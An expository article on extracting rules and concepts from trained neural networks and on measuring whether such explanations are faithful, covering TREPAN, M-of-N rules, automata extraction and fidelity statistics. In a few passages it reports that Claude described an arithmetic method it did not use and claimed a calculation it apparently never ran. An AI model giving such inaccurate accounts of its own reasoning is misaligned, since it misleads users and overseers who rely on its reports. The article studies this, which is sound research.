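# Extracting the decision logic of a trained model: fidelity measures and their limits

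## What is extracted, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts on examples until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network approves a loan or picks the next word of a sentence. Post-hoc extraction tries to recover such rules, or the concepts behind them, from a trained network without changing its weights. Researchers began in the 1990s by extracting if-then rules from small networks. By 2026 they were also splitting the internal activity of large language models into parts that a person can name, and generating plain-language descriptions of it. An explanation may describe how the network reaches its answers, or it may only reproduce those answers by a different method, and it is hard to tell which.

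### Activations

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list that comes out for one input is that layer's activation, and the next layer takes it as input. Cut the network after some layer, and everything before the cut is a function h that turns the input x into an activation, while everything after it is a function g that turns the activation into a decision. The whole model is then

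f(x) = g(h(x)).

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Its middle layer computes two numbers, income minus debt and debt minus income, and sets each to zero if it is negative. For an income of 3 and a debt of 1, the activation h(x) is (2, 0). The last step, g, subtracts the second number from the first and approves the loan if the result is above 1. Here the result is 2, so the network approves the loan.

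*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the notation and defines a concept as a function c that assigns every input a number between 0 and 1. For "striped", c(x) is 1 for a photograph of a zebra and 0 for one of a bare wall. To extract the concept, a researcher looks for a function e on activations such that e(h(x)) approximates c(x). A feature is the unit, direction or dictionary entry in the model that e reads. In the loan network, the first number of the activation is a perfect feature for "income exceeds debt" because it is above zero exactly when the concept holds.

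### Readable weights and black boxes

Researchers call a network a black box even though anyone with a copy of its weights can repeat every multiplication. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but doesn't make the function any less complicated.

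*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers a strict test of whether a model is too complicated to understand, called simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan network passes this test, but a modern language model falls far short. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and the strategies it learned in training "arrive inscrutable to us". The test also implies, though many people in the field would resist the conclusion, that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, because a long enough list or a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

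The alternative to extraction is to build a model that people can read from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, h produces a list of concept scores and g receives only those scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends built-in readability to language models. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and points to a list of three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in American courts. As Lipton notes, post-hoc extraction doesn't require giving up predictive performance. However, it produces a separate explanation, and someone has to establish how well that explanation fits the model.

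### Four properties that come apart

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model r that a researcher builds to give the same outputs as the trained model f. Its accuracy is how often r(x) is the right answer, and its fidelity is how often r(x) equals f(x) on a stated set of inputs. Both measures depend only on outputs, not on how they are computed. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produces f(x), and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) defines "fidelity" as the degree of faithfulness, so a paper that reports high fidelity may mean either that the outputs match or that the explanation describes the model's computation.

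An explanation can be faithful to a model without being accurate about the world, as in a medical case that Lipton recounts. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" agrees with the model, but a hospital that used it to decide who can wait would endanger the patients who most need care.

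A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful to what the model computes. Rudin gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that black defendants will be re-arrested. That rule would be wrong about how the model makes its predictions. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

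An explanation can also be factually correct but misdescribe the model. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths. One estimates the total, another works out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. In an exchange published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, Claude was asked how it got the answer and said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method also gives 95, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it.

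Plausibility separates from the other three just as easily.

- *From accuracy.* Given the cosine of a large number to work out, Claude sometimes reports having run a calculation. Anthropic's tools found no evidence of one, and the answer appears to be a guess in respectable dress.
- *From fidelity.* Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, describe a bank employee who refuses a loan out of dislike and backs the refusal with a made-up explanation of what the model recommended. The customer may well believe it, whatever the model's output was.
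- *From faithfulness.* Schneider and colleagues took explanations that highlight the words behind a text classifier's decision, and either deleted certain words from them or distorted the importance scores at random. In an experiment with 200 participants the doctored versions fooled people.

An explanation can have both fidelity and plausibility without being faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) note in *How do I fool you?* that a high-fidelity explanation may not reflect a model's biases, and their user study showed that such explanations can lead domain experts to trust a model they should not.

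### Jacovi and Goldberg's account

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an influential opinion piece from natural language processing, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and argues that faithfulness should be tested separately from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-written "correct" explanations, which record how people think the task should be done, because the model may do it differently or badly. Nor do they accept an explanation's usefulness to users as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation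 marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because they would trust the predictions with better-looking highlights, even though the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that even models designed to be interpretable need to be shown to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed answer to what a reasoning process is or when two of them are the same. They identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, which they set out without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which justifies using fidelity to test faithfulness. The second is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar, which leads researchers to check whether an explanation stays stable under small changes to the input. The third is that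 some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies deleting the supposedly important words to see if the decision changes.

The assumption about equal predictions is false, and a small example suffices to show it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a dial of 59 numbers, the way 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. The networks place each number at an angle on a circle. Some then follow a procedure known as the Clock: they add the angles of the two inputs a and b, and score each candidate answer c by

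cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/59. Others follow what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. They average the two points, which lands them inside the circle, and their score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the same for every candidate c and is never zero, because 59 is odd, so both formulas pick the same answer for every pair of inputs. A surrogate built on either formula would have perfect fidelity to the other but would misdescribe how the other works. The formulas differ only in the size of their scores. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

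*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, reports that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. At that level of description, they compute in the same way. The computation that an explanation has to match therefore depends partly on how finely it is described.

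Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and leaves information out, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one, so showing that another method is unfaithful is not very informative. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

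This seems right, but measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg leave to others to construct. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers one candidate. It defines the faithfulness of importance scores relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered states that the interventions create. This expresses the degree of faithfulness as a number, but the result holds only for the interventions in the set.

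### Measuring without the true explanation

Researchers can almost never compare an explanation with the true one. They can inspect every number in the network, but they have no independent description of the model's reasons to check against. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that without such a ground truth there is no gold metric, and that the existing metrics are proxies. The exceptions are toy networks whose workings researchers know in advance. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for tracing computations, on one such network and finds that they can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The result matches the model's behaviour but does not show how the model produces it.

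Substitutes can also contradict one another. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as negative because it contains "dull" and "tedious", either of which would be enough, and the explanation names only "dull". One common measure, sufficiency, tests how far the model's score falls when every word except the named one is deleted. The score does not fall, so the explanation is perfect by this measure. Another measure, comprehensiveness, deletes only the named word, which should lower the score if the explanation is faithful. The score stays the same because "tedious" is still there, so the explanation is worthless by this measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They analyse eight measures and conclude that the disagreement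 is not measurement error. Highlighting a word can mean that the decision depends on it or that it suffices for the decision, and the demand for faithfulness does not specify which meaning is intended. Jacovi and Goldberg had come to a similar view in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which calls the requirement "vague and incomplete" and redefines it as accuracy about what caused the decision.

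Some researchers prefer to define faithfulness without reference to the model's internals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition is testable and often captures what a user wants, but its strictness depends on which inputs count as related. Rudin's rule about race would pass if the related inputs were other defendants from the same population, but it would fail on a pair of defendants who differed only in race, because the model makes the same prediction for both.

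Most work on extraction relies on three families of measure. Output agreement is how often the explanation or surrogate gives the same output as the model. Reconstruction error is the distance between an activation h(x) and its reconstruction from the extracted features. Concept correlation is how closely a feature's activity follows the presence of a labelled concept. In a fourth test, intervention, researchers change a value inside the model and observe the output. For example, when Anthropic's researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude, its answer for the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento.

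## Extracting rules from a trained network

The first surrogates for neural networks were sets of if-then rules, each stating conditions on the input and the resulting decision. A decision tree tests such conditions in order, and each path from the first test to a decision amounts to one rule. For a network that reads sequences, such as strings of letters, researchers extract an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another with each symbol it reads.

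Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced the field's usual classification, which sorts methods into three classes by how much of the network's internals they use. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) defines decompositional methods as those that generate rules from the network's parameters, pedagogical methods as those that generate them from its behaviour, and eclectic methods as those that combine the two.

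A method's class affects what its rules can be evidence for. A pedagogical method uses only inputs and outputs, so it cannot distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network, which give identical answers. A decompositional method at least starts from the network's internal computation, but Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) point out in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* that the rules become complicated and computationally demanding to extract as networks grow.

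### Rules from weights: M-of-N

A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, called the bias. If all its inputs are 0 or 1 and its output is always close to 0 or 1, the unit is already a rule, and the difficulty is writing that rule briefly. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) look for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true".

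Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a six-step rule-extraction method. Its example is a unit Z with a bias of 10.9 and seven inputs, A to G. The links from A, C and F have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four have weights of 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0.

1. Group links with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here that leaves one group of three links and one of four.
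2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 6.1 for A, C and F and 1.1 for the rest.
3. Delete groups that can't change the outcome. If one of A, C and F is true, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too low. If two are true, it is at least 12.2, which is enough. The four small links never matter, so they go. Where arithmetic doesn't settle the question, the method deletes any group that no training example needs.
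4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, since the first three steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on. This unit doesn't need it.
5. Write out what is left as a weighted rule: Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible: Z is true if 2 of {A, C, F} are true.

The rule agrees with the original weights on all 128 combinations of this unit's inputs. With a bias of 10.55, it would fail when only the input with weight 6.2 and the four inputs with small weights are on. Their original weights add up to 10.6, which would switch the unit on, but their averaged weights add up to 10.5, which would leave it off.

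Earlier methods searched for every set of links large enough to exceed the bias. For unit Z this gives three rules (A and C, A and F, C and F), and the number of sets to check doubles with every added link. Towell and Shavlik compared a version of this search with M-of-N on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, from 53 positive and 53 negative examples. The other was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene, from 1,000 examples. The search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, and matched the network on about 87% of the training examples on both problems. The M-of-N rules matched it on 99% and 93%. There were also fewer of them than in the biologists' starting set, which had 14 rules for promoters.

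Agreement was much lower on the examples the network got wrong, where the M-of-N rules gave the network's answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The rules would therefore usually not help a biologist understand why the network had misclassified a sequence.

The method also depends on how the network is initialized. Towell and Shavlik translated textbook rules into initial weights, so the hidden units had known meanings before training, and they assume that training preserves those meanings. They acknowledge that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* addresses networks without such labelled units, using validity interval analysis. This technique can verify that a proposed M-of-N rule is consistent with a network, but it came without a way to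 search for a concise set of rules.

### A tree grown by querying the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treats the network as an oracle that can label any input, so it doesn't need to examine the weights. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples as the tree gets deeper, because each test splits the data, but TREPAN can make more by constructing new inputs and having the network label them.

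It first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree one node at a time, and always expands the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and goes first.

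To choose the test at a node, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 examples that satisfy all the earlier tests on the path, generating new ones if the training data run short. It finds the best test on a single feature, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an M-of-N test. TREPAN makes a node a leaf when further queries show, with high confidence, that the network classifies nearly all inputs there the same way. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 tests.

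| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement with network | Tests in tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

All the scores come from examples that neither the network nor the tree had trained on. On the protein-coding data, a conventional program that learned directly from the examples used 155 tests and was slightly less accurate, at 90.3%. TREPAN's trees have fewer tests partly because an M-of-N test counts as one test however many conditions it lists, but its protein-coding tree had only 36 conditions in total.

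TREPAN's weakness is the artificial examples it generates. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can combine values that never occur together. For a loan network, it might generate an applicant with the lowest income on file and the highest debt, then fit part of the tree to the network's output for that applicant.

TREPAN needs only a model's answers, so it works on any kind of model, and the approach is still in use. *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, fits a standard decision tree to the outputs of clinical networks and turns its paths into logical rules. A breast cancer network with 94% accuracy yielded 14 rules with 89% accuracy. Alsowail and colleagues then removed rules and retested, ending with four rules and 92% accuracy. For diabetes, they reduced 31 rules to eight, which had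 73% accuracy compared with the network's 77%. However, they mostly kept or dropped rules based on how accurately they classified the patients. This standard penalizes a rule for reproducing the network's mistakes, so pruning can make the rule set more accurate but a worse description of the network.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each. When the sequence ends, a classifier accepts or rejects it based on the final vector. Turning the network into an automaton requires deciding which vectors to treat as the same state. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number into equal intervals and treated vectors in the same cell of the resulting grid as one state. Their networks had 8 numbers per vector. With two intervals per number, the grid has 256 cells for 8 numbers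 and about 10³⁰ for 100.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) starts from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher who can answer membership queries (whether a given word is acceptable) and equivalence queries (whether a proposed automaton is right and, if not, which word it gets wrong). Running the network on a word answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many words to compare, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by examining the network's state vectors. This makes their method a mixture under the 1995 classification.

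Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. After a few membership queries, L* proposes an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", that switches whenever it reads an a. To check this automaton, the method builds a second, cruder one from the network's vectors, starting with all of them in a single cell. Reading an a takes the proposed automaton from "even" to "odd", but the vectors before and after are in the same cell, so the two automata conflict. The method then runs the network on words that would tell the two states apart, here the empty word and "a". If the network's outputs differ from those of the proposed automaton, L* gets a counterexample and revises the automaton. In this case the outputs match, so the cell is too coarse, and a small classifier splits it in two. The comparison restarts and continues until the two automata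 agree.

Every counterexample found this way is a word on which the network and the proposed automaton really differ, and every state in the final automaton reflects a real distinction in the network's behaviour. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, because the method explores onward from only the first vector it finds in each cell. In the example, if the vectors fall neatly into the two cells, the method stops after trying words of at most two letters, so it would miss the error if the network wrongly accepted "aaa".

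Even so, the method exposed failures that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks that scored 100% on both training and test data for simple languages. It produced specific words that some of the networks misclassified, which showed that those networks had not learned the intended language. For some networks, the proposed automaton grew past 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited the time or size and took the last automaton proposed.

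### An exact tree, and its size

Many networks can be translated exactly into a decision tree. A ReLU unit is off, meaning it outputs zero, when its sum is negative, and otherwise it passes the sum on unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the output is a linear formula in the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues build a tree that tests, layer by layer, whether each hidden unit's sum is above zero. Units that are off drop out of all later sums, so every test becomes a linear inequality in the original inputs, and every path ends in a linear formula for the output.

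The loan network from the previous section has two such units, income minus debt and debt minus income. The tree tests whether each is positive, which gives four paths. The procedure deletes the path where both are positive, because that is impossible. If only income minus debt is positive, the network's score equals that difference, and the network approves the loan if the difference is above 1. On the other two paths the score is zero or negative, and the network refuses the loan. The tree matches the network's output for every possible applicant, and here it simplifies to a single rule, which is to approve the loan if income exceeds debt by more than 10,000 dollars.

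With n hidden units, the tree can have up to 2ⁿ paths. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of five units, for which the limit is 1,024. After they removed contradictory paths, an average of 13 rules remained for an artificial problem with two inputs and 46 for a dataset for detecting forged banknotes. The rules agreed with the network 100% of the time on every dataset. A network with four layers of 256 units, small by modern standards, raises the limit to about 10³⁰⁸. If its inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, a single path can contain 1,024 inequalities with 784 coefficients each. Explaining one decision can therefore take about 800,000 numbers, roughly twice the number of weights in the network.

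The exact tree of a large network is harder to read than the network itself, but a slightly less faithful tree can be much smaller. For the banknote networks, Nguyen and colleagues also tried a mixed method that fits an ordinary decision tree to the activations of the last hidden layer, then uses the weights to rewrite its tests in terms of the inputs. This method needed about 4 rules instead of 46 and agreed with the network 99.8% of the time. A tree restricted to tests on single inputs needed 12 rules and agreed 98.9% of the time, though each of its rules is easier to read because none involves a weighted sum. On a harder problem from particle physics, agreement fell to 87% for the mixed method and 85% for the single-input tree.

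The exact tree can be more complicated than the behaviour it describes. The loan network's tree, for example, has three rules where one inequality would do. But nobody has a general way to find such simpler descriptions in a large network, and looking for them is the original extraction problem again.

### Rules from the hidden units of deep networks

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroLogic, a method that extracts approximate rules from a few hidden units per class. NeuroLogic picks a layer and finds the units that are on for at least 95% of a class's examples and are specific to that class. It then goes one layer down, finds the units that contribute most to those, and gives each the threshold that best separates the class from the others. Whether a unit is above its threshold becomes a true-or-false condition. NeuroLogic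 runs the class's examples through the network, records which combinations of true and false occur, and joins these combinations with "or" to form the rule for the class.

On the classic dataset of 150 iris flowers, three short rules, one per species, sort the flowers exactly as a network with two hidden layers of 12 units does, including its mistakes. The rules get longer on larger problems. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units, the rule for each digit joins an average of 1,636 combinations, and the rules classify 89.4% of new images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, NeuroLogic uses 15 conditions per class and an average of 236 combinations. These rules classify 71.3% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the network.

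These scores measure how often images are classified correctly, not how often the rules agree with the network. If both ResNet figures come from the same images, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 47% to 95% of them.

The ResNet rules also leave most of the network unexplained. NeuroLogic reads the activations that feed the output layer, so its rules don't explain the processing that produces those activations. To interpret a condition, Geng and colleagues cover part of an image and check that the condition switches from true to false, then have a person look at the parts that matter across many images. In one resulting rule, nose, ears and legs together mean "English Springer", a breed of dog. The rule covers all 892 springer images, but it is false when read as an English sentence, because every other breed has a nose, ears and legs too. Whatever lets the network recognise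 a springer is in the numerical conditions and is missing from the names given to them.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision models, spread information across many units and positions, which makes units with a clear meaning harder to find. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system called NeSyViT that adds such units in a new layer, attached to a vision transformer's summary of the image. Training pushes the layer to use few units per image and to keep each clearly on or off. A rule-learning program then turns the on-off patterns into an ordered list of rules with exceptions. The rules can be short, but their conditions refer to the added layer, not to parts of the original transformer, so they describe the transformer only as well as that layer does.

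Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, work from the original weights of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They study attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. As conditions they use features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries of directions in the activations. For an output feature with direction u, an earlier feature k and a current feature q, they compute two numbers:

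value score = d<sub>k</sub>ᵀ W<sub>V</sub>ᵀ u

attention score = d<sub>q</sub>ᵀ W<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ W<sub>K</sub> d<sub>k</sub>

Here d<sub>k</sub> and d<sub>q</sub> are the directions of the two input features, and the W's are the head's weight matrices. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k, and the value score measures how much k then raises or lowers the output feature. If both are positive, they give a skip-gram rule in which k, followed at any distance by q, activates the output feature. One feature in the first layer follows the rule "If … then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132.

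When k draws attention strongly but has a negative value score, it creates an absence rule. Another first-layer feature responds to "://" followed by "com", so it looks like a detector for web addresses, but the word "twitter" anywhere earlier in the text diverts the head's attention and suppresses the feature. A researcher who studied only the texts that activate the feature would easily miss this. Friedman and colleagues checked such cases by adding the distracting word to the start of a text up to four times, and the average activation fell with each copy. They report absence rules in over a quarter of first-layer features. They also found a few counting rules, such as a feature that responds more strongly the more often "games" appears.

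The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 features sampled from each head to see whether they could predict when a feature is active. Around 100 rules per feature describe a majority of features well, with worse results in the higher layers. The test is lenient because it compares each feature's strongest activations with texts where the feature is completely inactive, leaving out weak activations. Each set of 100 rules also describes only one feature in one attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and its feed-forward layers, which these rules don't cover, would need their own descriptions.

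## Agreement with the model's outputs

The percentages of agreement in the previous section, such as 94.1% for TREPAN's heart disease tree, are fidelity scores. For a surrogate r, a model f and a set X of inputs,

fidelity(r) = (number of x in X with r(x) = f(x)) / (number of x in X).

The formula goes back to Craven and Shavlik's work on TREPAN. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues write in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that it is still the popular measure of quality for surrogates that cover a whole model.

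When a model outputs a number, such as a credit score, its surrogate will rarely give exactly the same one. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, list two common substitutes: the average squared difference between the outputs, and the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate leaves unexplained. Subtracting that share from 1 gives

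R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − r(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average output. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the average scores 0.

Agreement on scores and agreement on decisions can rank surrogates differently. Suppose the loan network gives four applicants scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and approves those above 1. A surrogate that scores them 0, 1, 2 and 2 has an R² of 0.8 but makes the same four decisions. Another that scores them 0, 1.1, 2 and 3 has an R² of 0.998 but approves the second applicant, whom the network refuses.

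### When one answer dominates

If a model refuses 95% of loan applications, the rule "always refuse" has a fidelity of 95%, even though it doesn't identify any of the applications the model approves.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement we would expect if the surrogate gave out its answers at random in the same proportions, then

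κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

For "always refuse", c is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ is 0. A second surrogate might refuse 95% of applicants, as the model does, and approve half of the people the model approves. It would also agree with the model 95% of the time, but c would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ would be about 0.47. The two surrogates have the same fidelity, but only the second reproduces any of the model's approvals.

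Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, use an F-score instead. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the surrogate's positive predictions that the model also makes and the share of the model's positive predictions that the surrogate also makes. They extracted small decision trees, with at most 32 rules each, from models trained on text and online behaviour. One model identified news posts about atheism, which made up about 4% of the collection. Its tree had a fidelity of 96.4%, barely more than always answering no would get, and an F-score of 32.7%. Another model predicted which Flickr photographs would attract many comments, and about 37% of them did. Its tree almost always answered no, with a fidelity of 63.2% and an F-score of 0.8%. When Ramon and colleagues built the Flickr tree from 30 groups of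 related features instead of single features, fidelity rose to 83.7% and the F-score to 78.1%.

The F-score depends on which answer counts as positive. If refusals count as positive instead of approvals, "always refuse" gets an F-score of 97%. Kappa is the same whichever answer counts as positive.

### What a sample of queries can guarantee

Fidelity has to be estimated from a sample because nobody can run a network on every possible applicant. A standard result in learning theory gives the sample size needed for a reliable estimate.

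Suppose a researcher queries the model on m random inputs and then picks, from a class of H possible surrogates, one that agrees with the model on all of them. Call a surrogate bad if it disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of all inputs. A bad surrogate passes one random query with a probability below 1 − ε. It passes all m with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most H bad surrogates, so the probability that any of them passes is below He<sup>−εm</sup>. This is no more than δ if

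m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ).

For a class of a million surrogates and ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20 × ln(20,000,000), or about 336.2. After 337 queries without a disagreement, the researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the surrogate's fidelity is at least 95%. The required number of queries grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, so even a trillion surrogates would require only 613. The bound depends on class size because the researcher chose the surrogate after seeing the answers. A researcher who fixes the surrogate in advance has H = 1 and needs 60 queries.

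Real surrogates usually disagree with the model somewhere. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extend the result to surrogates that disagree on up to k of the m queries:

m ≥ (1/ε) [ln(H(k + 1)ε<sup>1−k</sup>/δ) + k] + k.

Allowing five disagreements (k = 5) in the same example raises the number of queries from 337 to 717. That is more than enough, since a direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 570. The formula isn't safe for k = 0, however. A step in the proof fails there, and the formula gives 277 queries, fewer than the standard argument requires.

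Ozaki and colleagues applied their method to four language models of the BERT family. Each test sentence described someone by period of birth, place and occupation, and the model had to fill in a blank with "she" or "he". They extracted trees with 3 to 18 tests, aiming for 90% confidence in a fidelity of at least 80%, for which the formula required between 124 and 546 queries. Every tree disagreed with its model on less than 20% of the sample. Occupation mattered most, and the rule that a nurse is "she" accounted for half of the most frequent rules. The five periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 different sentences, so where the formula required more than 360 queries, testing every sentence would have taken fewer queries and given the exact fidelity.

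The guarantee holds only for inputs from the same source as the queries. It also doesn't limit where the disagreements fall. If 4% of applicants are over 70, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could disagree with the model on all of them.

### From agreement to reasons

Anyone who presents a surrogate as an explanation of a model relies on an argument like this one, usually without spelling it out:

1. The surrogate gave the model's answer on nearly all the sampled inputs.
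2. So it will give the model's answer on nearly all other inputs from the same source.
3. It will also do so on unusual inputs, where properties that normally go together come apart.
4. Two functions that give the same answers use the same features in the same way.
5. So the surrogate's rules are the model's reasons.

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who lives in postcode A and refuses everyone else. A surrogate approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 dollars. The bank has 1,000 applicants:

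| | Earns over $30,000 | Earns less |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in A | 475 (both approve) | 25 (only the model approves) |
| Lives elsewhere | 25 (only the surrogate approves) | 475 (both refuse) |

The surrogate's fidelity is 95%. Because the model approves half of the applicants, base rates contribute little to this score (κ is 0.9). Fidelity would again be about 95% for another thousand applicants from the same population.

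The argument fails for unusual inputs. If high earners were as common outside postcode A as inside it, the model and the surrogate would give different outputs for half of the applicants. Fidelity would drop from 95% to 50% although neither had changed. The mistake also misleads applicants. Someone who lives outside A and earns 25,000 dollars will hear that their income was too low, when moving to A would change the decision and a raise wouldn't.

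Submitting the same application twice with different postcodes exposes the postcode rule. Schneider and colleagues prove that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different decisions, an explanation can't hide that the feature matters. The test needs only the model's decisions, but someone has to think of varying the postcode, and real data may never contain two applications that differ only in that feature.

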